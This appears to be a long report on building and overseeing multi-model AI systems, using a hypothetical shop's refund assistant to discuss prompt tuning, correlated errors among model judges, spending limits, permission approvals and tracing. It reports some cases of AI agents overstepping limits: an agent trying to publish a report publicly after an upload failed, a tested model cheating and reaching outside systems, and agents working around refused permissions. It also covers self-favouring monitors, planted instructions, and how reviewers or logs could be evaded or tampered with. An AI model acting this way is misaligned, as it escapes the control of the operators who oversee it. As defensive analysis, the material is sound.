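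GEPA makes more use of what happened during each run. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a loop:

1. Pick one version of the system and run it on a few practice requests, recording what every component received and returned.
2. Choose one component, taking each in turn.
3. Show a language model that component's prompt, the records, the scores and any written feedback, and ask it to find the cause of the failures and rewrite the prompt.
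4. Run the same requests again, and keep the new version only if the score has risen.
5. Test each version that survives on a larger set of requests.

The next round can start from any version that does best on at least one request, even if other versions have a higher average. This keeps the search from getting stuck refining a single approach. If the refund assistant wrongly paid for a damaged toaster, the records might show that the drafting model never received the rules for electrical goods. The fault would then lie in the prompt used to write the search query, although the mistake appeared in the decision.

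On six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of systems built on GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0% to 65.2%, while MIPROv2 reached 58.7%. A newer method, *ESPO* (2026), beat GEPA on average with each of the four additional models tested, and its prompts were 30% to 60% shorter. In its most striking result, Qwen3's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 15% with a basic prompt to 35% with GEPA and 91% with ESPO. Most of that gain came from fixing a mismatch in output format, so the low starting score was a poor measure of the model's arithmetic.

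Tuning doesn't always help. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tried six methods on eight models and found a statistically significant gain for only four of them. Models with better puzzle scores didn't clearly play better against a chess engine. At Verint, MIPROv2 produced prompts that did better on the company's own questions but no better on a public set, partly because the system more often replied that it didn't know.

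Tuning components on the whole system's score can make them harder to reuse, because the score rewards a component for anything that helps the whole, including making up for another component's weakness. GEPA has an option that takes the best version of each component from separately tuned systems and combines them. With GPT-4.1 Mini, this raised the average score by about one point. With the smaller Qwen3 8B, it lowered the average from 54.9% to 52.4%, and the score on one benchmark fell from 38.6% to 28.2%. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to when they combined the components, but the result shows that two well-tuned components can perform badly together.

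Results are mixed on whether a prompt tuned for one model works on others. Prompts that GEPA had tuned for Qwen3 8B gave GPT-4.1 Mini about three-quarters of the gain it got from prompts tuned for it. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), which cut prompts down to the parts a model needs, found that most of the shortened prompts worked on other models, though one failed on all of them. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), moving tuned prompts among 11 models lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that GEPA's prompts sometimes did worse than handwritten ones on models they hadn't been tuned for.

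The chess study suggests why the averages differ so much. Of 49 transfers of a tuned prompt to another model, 31 helped and 16 hurt. One model's prompt improved all seven other models, while the prompt that produced the largest gain on the model it was tuned for made five of the other seven worse. A tuned prompt is therefore a reasonable starting point for a new model, but its score on the old model won't necessarily hold on the new one.

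Small additions to a prompt can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse to search for harmless-looking additions that would make a model fail. Adding irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins to a prompt with a strict answer format cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition maths from 76% to 10%, because the model copied the format's placeholder instead of giving its answer. Nobody would write that prompt by accident, but prompts that have been extended over two years contain many leftover sentences, and a new model may respond to them differently.

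### What the remedies can do

The simplest protection is to ask the provider for a fixed version of the model. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends this so that developers control when updates happen. A fixed version gives the shop time to test, but only until the provider retires it.

Tests of single components take little effort and help to locate a fault. The shop can check that its payment tool won't pay the same refund twice, and that the router returns one of its permitted labels. But a prompt or a model is always tested in combination with particular other components. In the table of invented scores, testing the new prompt with the old model would have led the shop to reject the new prompt, even though it is part of the best pair.

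The shop therefore also needs tests of the whole system. Tursio built a set of 110 questions from its customers' use, sorted by difficulty and including questions that earlier versions had failed. When a new model arrives, Tursio's engineers run the set, rewrite the prompts behind any failures and repeat until every question passes. Then they run their older tests, and if anything new fails, they start the whole process again.

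A small test set can miss rare failures. If a new model breaks 1% of requests, 110 randomly chosen tests have a 67% chance of including at least one of those requests, and 300 have a 95% chance. Running each test once may not be enough, because a model can pass by luck. Xu and Wu cite a study of smaller models in which single runs missed 42% of the questions whose success rate had reliably changed. Retesting only the requests most at risk would save effort, but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single warning sign, such as low confidence, that identified them across tasks.

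Somebody also has to mark the answers, and the marker is often another model. On its own questions, Verint's best automatic marker accepted 90.5% of correct answers but also 37.5% of wrong ones. If $c$ is the true share of correct answers, the marker will accept a share

$$a = 0.905\,c + 0.375\,(1-c)$$

so $c = (a - 0.375)/0.53$. Suppose the marker accepts 74% of the old model's answers and 80% of the new one's. The true shares are then about 69% and 80%, and the improvement is 11 points, not six. This simple version assumes that the marker treats both models alike and that its error rates are known exactly. Casey and colleagues had only a small sample marked by people, so they calculated a range of plausible differences instead of one figure.

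The marker is also a component, and changing it affects the measurements. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document answers a search. Newer versions got some judgements wrong that older ones had got right, and the number of these new errors depended heavily on the prompt. If the shop upgrades its marker and its drafting model in the same week, it can't tell which caused a change in the score.

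A staged release can catch problems that the tests missed. The shop can first let the new version make decisions that nobody acts on and compare them with the old version's. It can then give the new version 5% of real requests, watch the share of refunds it approves, and gradually send it more. If the shop gets 1,000 requests a day, the new version will handle 50 of them at 5%, and a rare fault that affects one request in 1,000 will turn up about once every 20 days. With 60 days' notice of a shutdown, the shop might see that fault three times before it can no longer go back to the old model.

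### Replacing a part without retesting the whole

A component is replaceable in a technical sense if the system still runs after the swap. Shared protocols and schemas have made this common. It is much rarer to be able to replace a component and leave the rest untested:

| Part replaced | What software can confirm at once | What the shop still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Payment tool | It accepts the same fields and won't pay the same refund twice | Very little |
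| Order lookup | It returns the same fields | Whether "delivered" still means the same |
| Retriever | It returns passages with their sources and dates | Whether it finds the exceptions, and how the drafting model decides with the new passages |
| Drafting model | Its messages fit the schema | Its decisions and replies, with this prompt and this checker |
| Checking model | It returns a permitted verdict | Which of this drafting model's errors it catches |

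For the models, this is well short of what service-oriented software promises.

The shop can shorten the last column by moving work into ordinary code. If code takes the refund amount from the order record, a new drafting model can't change the amount, so the shop doesn't have to test it again. The same is true if code enforces the rule that no payment leaves without the checker's approval. The shop still has to test every new model on the judgements only a model can make, such as whether a customer's account describes damage.

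## Can models check one another if they make the same mistakes?

The refund assistant pays only if a second model approves the first model's draft. But the shop could easily use the same foundation model in separate calls to plan the steps, draft the decision and judge it. Each call has its own prompt and context, but a mistake the model learned in training can affect all three. If the policy excludes "consumable parts" and the model doesn't count a kettle's limescale filter as one, the drafting call will propose refunding the filter and the checking call will probably approve.

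Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes, but even models from rival companies may have been trained on much of the same text with similar methods. Models that were trained differently can still stop working at the same time if they run on the same provider's servers or in the same cloud.

Models can make the same mistakes without cooperating. Drexler's argument about critics mostly concerned collusion, in which models deliberately hide one another's faults. Cutting off communication between two models makes collusion harder, but it doesn't stop them from misreading the same sentence in the same way.

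### How much a second check adds

Suppose two checkers each get a fraction $e$ of cases wrong. Let $r$ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same cases. Then

$$P(\text{both err}) = e^2 + r\,e(1-e)$$

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from the correlation. If each checker is wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong in 1% of cases when $r = 0$ and in 5.5% when $r = 0.5$. So each checker catches 90% of the other's errors when they are independent, but only 45% when $r = 0.5$.

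Two wrong answers can still give themselves away by being different. If the right refund is nothing, and one model answers £38 and the other £19, code can spot the mismatch and send the case to staff. An error passes unnoticed only if the wrong answers match, so the probability above has to be multiplied by the chance $c$ of a match:

$$P(\text{unnoticed}) = c\left[e^2 + r\,e(1-e)\right]$$

With $c = 60\%$, the 5.5% falls to 3.3%. This reduction doesn't apply to the refund assistant, because its checker reads the draft and returns only a verdict. If the checker approves a bad draft, there is no second answer to compare it with. The shop could instead have the checker make its own decision without seeing the draft, and have code compare the two decisions.

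### When a model judges its own work

Developers often use a model as a judge to grade or approve other models' output. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges favour their own answers. Eight models from four developers answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed it.

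All eight models did this, including some whose answers ranked among the weakest. A list of grading criteria didn't remove the effect, and revealing the authors' names reduced it only slightly. Because the comparison holds the answer fixed, a model doesn't look biased just because it writes better answers. But the measure shows only that a judge disagrees with the others about its own work, and the others could be wrong.

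A model's rating of an action also depends on where the action appears in its context. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same action presented either in a fresh context, as something a user had submitted, or in the conversation as the model's own earlier turn. Models tended to rate the action as safer and more correct when it looked like their own. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code patch that had followed a planted instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk rating of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context and 0 when it had just leaked them itself.

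Telling a model that it had written something had little effect on the bias, and longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce it. The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the work itself, so a developer who tests a monitor on stored examples will tend to overrate it. Khullar and colleagues note that the result can resemble collusion, since a model judges its own actions leniently, but they think the cause is probably different.

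The refund workflow avoids this problem because its checker starts from a fresh context. The agent version could have the problem if the model checked its own proposed refund in the same conversation. A fresh context is easy to provide, but it doesn't change the training that the proposer and checker share.

### Different models, same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. They used answers from two public leaderboards and a third dataset they collected, in which models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

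| Data | Models | Items | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 multiple-choice questions | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 multiple-choice questions | 42% | 13% |
| Résumés | 20 | 1,800 pairs of résumé and job | Doesn't apply to ratings | Doesn't apply to ratings |

For the résumés, the researchers compared the models' ratings with 450 of their own. Two models of average accuracy from different companies had errors correlated at about 0.65.

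In the Hugging Face data, sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Both effects are small compared with the gap between 42% and 13%, so most of the agreement remains even between models with no obvious connection. In all three datasets, more accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for which company made them. On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though neither company has announced any link between the two models.

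These shared errors distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, this judge model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their mistakes correct wherever it had made the same ones. The overstatement was often greatest for models from the judge's own company. The judge also understated the accuracy of models better than itself, so a team that uses its old model to grade a new one could reject an improvement.

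The researchers also used the résumé data to simulate algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same or similar models and so fail the same people. Each simulated firm interviewed a quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead interviewed the applicants ranked highest by a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs, and careful human recruiters would have rejected them too, so the gap may overstate the harm.

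Choosing a judge from another company doesn't fully prevent favouritism. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice questions and the Llama model 51%. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes grew more similar as capability rose, including between models from different developers, but they don't know why.

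The highest correlations come from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probability forecasts on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Removing questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training made little difference.

Part of that correlation arises because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answer 50% to everything have perfectly correlated errors by this definition, because the same unpredictable events surprise them both. But the models also tended to overestimate the chance of "yes", which is a real shared mistake.

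### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

Suppose a fifth of the shop's cases are hard. Two checkers decide each hard case by separate coin tosses and get all the other cases right. Each is wrong on 10% of all cases. Both are wrong on a quarter of the hard cases, or 5% of all cases, so the formula gives a correlation of 0.44 even though the checkers have nothing in common except the cases.

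Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that earlier studies overlooked this possibility. A common baseline takes two models with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and expects them to be right or wrong together on a fraction

$$p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

of questions. Any agreement beyond that counts as similarity. Jo and colleagues used a baseline from educational testing that adds the difficulty of each question:

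$$P(\text{model } j \text{ is right on item } i) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is higher for easier items, and $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function $\Phi$ turns the total into a probability. On the same leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used, this one change greatly reduced the excess correlation, which went from strongly positive to slightly negative for some pairs of models.

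But we can judge a question's difficulty only by which models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them almost vanished, because the method treated any question that all those models failed as hard. The correlation reappeared once they added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation, and conclude that the Helm data can't settle the matter. The Hugging Face data do show some monoculture, since the models' clusters matched their developers and families better than their subject strengths.

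For the shop, the argument changes the remedy more than the risk. If two checkers are both wrong on the same 5% of cases, the shop makes bad decisions in those cases whether the cause is similar training or blurred photographs. A model with different training might help if the cause is similar training, but only clearer photographs would help if the cause is blur. The objection also weakens the findings on judges' favouritism less than it weakens the raw correlations, because those findings concern how a judge scores particular models.

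### What a panel adds

If one checker isn't independent enough, the shop could ask several and take a vote. A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel of $n$ judges is worth when the average correlation between their errors is $\bar r$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar r}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of thousands would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

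Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The real panel reached 72.0%, and its best member reached 71.8% alone. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The shop wouldn't know in advance which judge was best, so a panel might still be a sensible choice. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. On 29 of these, they all gave the same wrong answer, so there was no disagreement to signal an error.

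Kohli sorted the items by how much people had disagreed about them, and this measure of difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. That doesn't fully answer Jo and colleagues, because a question can be easy for people and hard for models. People also disagreed a lot about a third of the items, and the minority reading of an ambiguous sentence may not be an error.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to pick the better of two responses, on 400 pairs from a benchmark called RewardBench:

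| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in votes | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models from different companies erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between the strong models' errors hardly changed after controlling for how difficult each pair was for the small models. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of this correlation. If 3% of the key were wrong, judges that actually erred independently on 5% of pairs would appear to have errors correlated at about 0.33.

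Strong and weak models shared few errors, so the panel of eleven was worth the most independent votes. It was still less accurate than the three strongest models alone. Independence isn't enough to make a vote useful, since a coin toss is also independent of every model.

Counting correlated votes as separate evidence can also mislead a developer comparing two systems. On one kind of task, Hossain and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in 79% of samples when they treated every vote as independent, but in only 52% when they counted each pair of responses once.

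A panel of models can outperform a single judge even when the models make many of the same mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they did better than any individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for an existing model.

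### When the provider fails

AI services can also fail together when they depend on the same infrastructure. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. Cloudflare traced the fault to a file for its bot-detection software that had doubled in size and exceeded a limit. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals with separate models, but many of their users lost access to both.

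Unlike a shared mistake, an outage is obvious, and it needn't cause a wrong payment, since a missing verdict sends the case to staff.

Using a second provider can make stoppages more common. Suppose each provider is down 1% of the time, independently. If one provider runs both of the shop's models, refunds stop 1% of the time. If the drafter and the checker run on different providers, refunds stop whenever either provider is down, which is about 2% of the time. If each provider could stand in for the other, refunds would stop only when both were down, or 0.01% of the time, but the same model would draft and check during an outage. The 0.01% is also too optimistic, as the Cloudflare fault shows, because the providers may both depend on a third company that the shop has never dealt with.

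### Checks that fail in other ways

Using a checker from another provider reduces self-preference and some of the overlap in errors, but probably not most of the overlap. In the RewardBench test, errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 between Gemini models.

Giving the checker different information may do more. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows why in a mathematical model of learning. If a system trained on one random dataset has a probability $q$ of failing on some case, then $k$ systems trained on separate random datasets all fail with probability $q^k$. With $q = 10\%$ and three systems, that is 0.1%. But if all three are trained on the same dataset, and it has no examples of a rare kind of case, retraining can't supply them. Commercial language models are much more complicated, but the distinction still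 applies. Asking the same model twice can correct an unlucky choice of words, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

The same is true of the evidence in a single request. Two unrelated models that read the same forged repair report may both treat it as genuine, whereas a photograph or the manufacturer's record of faulty batches might contradict it. The refund assistant's checker never receives the customer's message, so the shop could have a quarantined model read the message and return one reason from a fixed list. Code could then compare that reason with the drafter's.

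Ordinary code is often the best check where a question has a definite answer. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge whether 3,241 programs were correct. The models' majority vote was right 82.4% of the time, while running a fifth of each program's tests gave the right verdict 87.6% of the time. The comparison gives the tests an advantage, because a program counted as correct only if it passed the full set, so running a fifth of them could never reject a correct program.

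Shu also tried replacing one model's vote with the test result, which raised accuracy to 85.6%. This can change the outcome only when the vote is 4–3, so a developer can skip the tests in every other case. But 370 of the panel's 569 errors came in votes that weren't close. If the shop ran its code only when its models disagreed, it could miss most of their shared mistakes. Comparing a refund with an order record takes so little work that the shop should do it every time.

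Formal proof extends this idea. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so it doesn't matter which model wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. The shop could use similar tools to prove that its program never pays more than the order's price. These tools can't prove that the kettle was cracked, and somebody still has to state the right rule. Jo and colleagues used Lean to check the proofs in their paper. This check confirms that their theorems follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions fit real language models.

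People seem to make more varied mistakes than models do. On Kohli's measure, human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. Spiro cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors, although that research may have measured errors differently. The human community's combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, about half the best model's.

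A reviewer who reads the model's recommendation first may lose some of this independence. Spiro looked for signs that forecasters had started making the same errors as the models after ChatGPT's launch and found no clear effect, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The forecasters were also skilled, so the result may not apply to tired staff working through a queue of refunds. The shop could have staff decide a random sample of cases before they see the model's answer, which would take more time but keep the two judgements separate.

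### What this means for diverse critics

In his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler relies on diverse critics, any one of which could expose a deception. This works against collusion, but critics that share a blind spot can all be honest and still miss the same flaw, and adding more critics of the same kind then helps very little. The shop can't solve this by acting whenever a single critic objects, either. Kohli's nine judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items. Sending every disagreement to a person would have meant reviewing all 681 and still missing the 29 items on which the judges agreed and were wrong. Routine refunds would cause fewer disagreements than Kohli's deliberately ambiguous sentences, but the shop would still face a trade-off between human review and missed errors.

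In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler proposes that people choose between plans with advice from competing AI systems. If the advisers share a blind spot, their recommendation will be unanimous, and people may find that reassuring. When Kohli's judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate, independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous.

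This evidence counts against Drexler's expectation that diversity would come naturally, but it doesn't refute his argument, because he made diversity a condition of it. Developers have built many models, but the most capable ones tend to fail on the same questions, and the models that fail differently are often much weaker. The diversity he wanted is easier to find outside language models, in tests, records, proof checkers and people.

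A developer also has to measure how much the models' mistakes overlap, because it can't tell much from the names of the companies behind the models. The shop could take 500 past cases that staff have investigated fully and run both models on them. If the drafter gets 50 wrong, the shop can count how many of those 50 the checker catches. Catching 45 would mean the checker's mistakes are close to independent of the drafter's. If the checker caught only 23, more than half of the drafter's mistakes would still lead to a wrong decision, however high the checker's overall accuracy.

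## Can operators limit a system and reconstruct what it did?

If the refund assistant's checking model misses half of the drafting model's mistakes, the shop has to limit what those mistakes can cost and keep a record so staff can find them later. Capping each refund at the order's price is an enforced limit because ordinary code applies the cap whatever the models write. The same rule in a prompt would be an instructed limit, and Sikaroudi's airline agents broke such a limit in about a quarter of tasks when customers pressured them.

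### What each limit bounds

The shop might set these limits in code:

| Limit | Setting | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 30,000 per request | The model bill | What the model does with the tokens |
| Time | 60 seconds per request | How long a stuck request runs | A payment, which takes about a second |
| Spending | The order's price for one refund, £1,000 a day in total | The money that can leave | Wrongful refunds below the caps |
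| Tools | Order lookup and refund payment | The kinds of action available | Misuse of those two tools |
| Credentials | Read access to this customer's order, refunds to the original card only | The records and accounts within reach | Mistakes about this order |
| Isolated execution | No access to other files, and network access only to the model provider and the two tools | Damage to the shop's other systems | Anything sent over the permitted connections |
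| Human approval | Refunds over £100, and any message that mentions an injury | Costly or sensitive cases | Cases that staff approve without reading |

The spending caps are the only ones that directly limit the shop's losses. If the assistant makes at most $n$ automatic refunds a day, each no larger than $c$, and the daily cap is $D$, then over the $T$ days before anyone notices a fault the shop can lose at most

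$$L = T \times \min(nc,\, D)$$

A system that can issue 50 refunds a day of up to £100 each could pay out up to £35,000 between weekly checks of the accounts. A daily cap of £1,000 reduces that maximum to £7,000.

The code has to reserve the money for each refund before paying it. Suppose the assistant has refunded £950 today and ten copies of it each try to refund another £50. If every copy reads the total before any copy updates it, all ten will pay and the total will reach £1,450.

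An agent may also respond to a limit by finding another way to do the task. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of permission decisions, reports that agents look for alternatives by design after a user refuses a request, and that they can respect every permission and still do more than the task required. The alternative is often harmless, but not always. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but a separate check blocked it. If the agent version of the refund assistant could also issue gift vouchers, it might respond to a refused refund by issuing a voucher for the same amount, so the daily cap should cover both.

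The UK's AI Security Institute reported a more serious case from its own testing. It had misconfigured a test of hacking ability, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Blocking access to the outside service would have closed that route, whatever the model intended.

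### What current agents may do by default

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent, Codex, has no network access by default, and the operating system typically confines it to the folder it is working in. Codex has to ask before exceeding these limits. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows connections to expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

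When an agent asks to act outside its permitted area, a second agent can answer in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside its permitted area. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, it would have interrupted the user 720 times.

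Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code used to ask users before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

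Reviewers of this kind fall between the two sorts of limit, because software outside the working model enforces the refusal but another model, which can be wrong, decides what to refuse. In tests, Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewing agent refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task, but they don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, or act inside the permitted area, which the reviewer doesn't check.

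Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped, although in January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. Newer models can work for longer, so these figures may already be low. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them were still watching.

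### Do people read what they approve?

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one request to run an obviously dangerous command while working on coding tasks. The testers refused 13.6% of these requests, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more permission requests.

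Adding human approval on top of the classifier would have helped very little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. But the testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing a product it wanted to make the default.

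Developers also report approving actions without much attention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. Of the developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice, 70% often skipped close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after adjusting for how long and how often people had used agents. The survey sample wasn't representative.

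Approval works better when users are asked for it less often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided on each action themselves, some relied on a model's review, and some wrote rules in advance, such as "never" or "ask" for spending money. The rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the people who decided on each action. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved most of the agent's requests. Deciding on each action did slightly better than the model's review, the opposite of Anthropic's result, but 18 requests are too few to tire anyone much.

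User review also depends on what the request shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 analysis of 290 problem reports, found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code the file contains.

The shop's staff member should therefore see "refund £140 to the original card for order 5102", next to the customer's photograph and the policy. The shop can also add a few claims it knows are false and count how many of them the staff reject. Without such a test, it can't tell whether an approver is checking claims carefully or approving them without reading.

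### What a trace records

A trace, the step-by-step record of one run, consists of spans, each of which covers one operation and when it started and finished. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, now includes conventions for AI systems. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to a model that produce a response or request a tool call. A table by Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, lists the standard names of operations. With those names, the refund for the cracked kettle would look like this:

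| Event | Operation name | What the shop should save |
|---|---|---|
| The router labels the message | `chat` | The model's name and version, the message and the label |
| The retriever finds the policy | `retrieval` | The passages, with their dates and versions |
| The drafting model requests the order | `chat` | Its full context and the tool call |
| Software looks up order 4471 | `execute_tool` | The order number and the record returned |
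| The drafting model proposes £38 | `chat` | The fields and the written explanation |
| The checking model approves | `chat` | What it received and its verdict |
| Code compares the refund with the order | The shop's own name | Both amounts, the rule and the result |
| The payment tool sends the money | `execute_tool` | The refund's identifier and the payment reference |

Much of the information in the last column is recorded only if the shop asks for it. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, notes that recording content is optional under the conventions. A default trace might show that the drafting model used 2,400 tokens in 1.8 seconds but not its input or output text. Recording that text means keeping customers' personal details, so the shop must also restrict who can read the traces and decide when to delete them.

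The conventions are also unfinished. A version history by Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in each of five successive releases. One change renamed the field that identifies a model's provider, so a search that uses only the new name will miss older records. Few developers face this problem yet, since only 20% of those surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions at all.

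Operators also need to protect records from the system they describe. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning, which made the incidents much easier to notice. He argues that developers should now treat the tools that record and display this evidence as critical to security, because a more capable agent might tamper with them. In the refund assistant, the orchestrator and the payment tool should write the trace to a store that no model can edit.

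### Finding the step that went wrong

A complete trace shows what happened but not which step was to blame. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{the run succeeds once step } t \text{ is corrected}\,\}$$

"Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?" tested whether language models could find the decisive errors that people had marked in failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. A decisive error was the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best results were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and only 14.2% for naming the exact step. Newer models probably do better, but some of the difficulty comes from asking for a single decisive error. Suppose the retriever returns a withdrawn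 policy, the drafting model proposes a payment based on it, and the checking model approves. The retriever made the decisive error by this definition, although a better checker would also have prevented the payment and might be easier to build.

The shop can test a suspected cause by replaying the case with one step changed, using a payment tool that moves no money. Because models' answers vary, it has to replay each version several times. Suppose the assistant decides correctly in 40% of replays with the old policy and 90% with the current one. If the shop replayed each version only once, both decisions would be right or both wrong 42% of the time ($0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1$), and the shop might wrongly conclude that the policy made no difference.

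### Reasoning that a trace doesn't contain

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Some providers withhold this text from developers. They may instead return a summary, or an encrypted block that the developer's program can send back with the next call but can't read. The shop's trace would then show that reasoning took place, and perhaps how many tokens it used.

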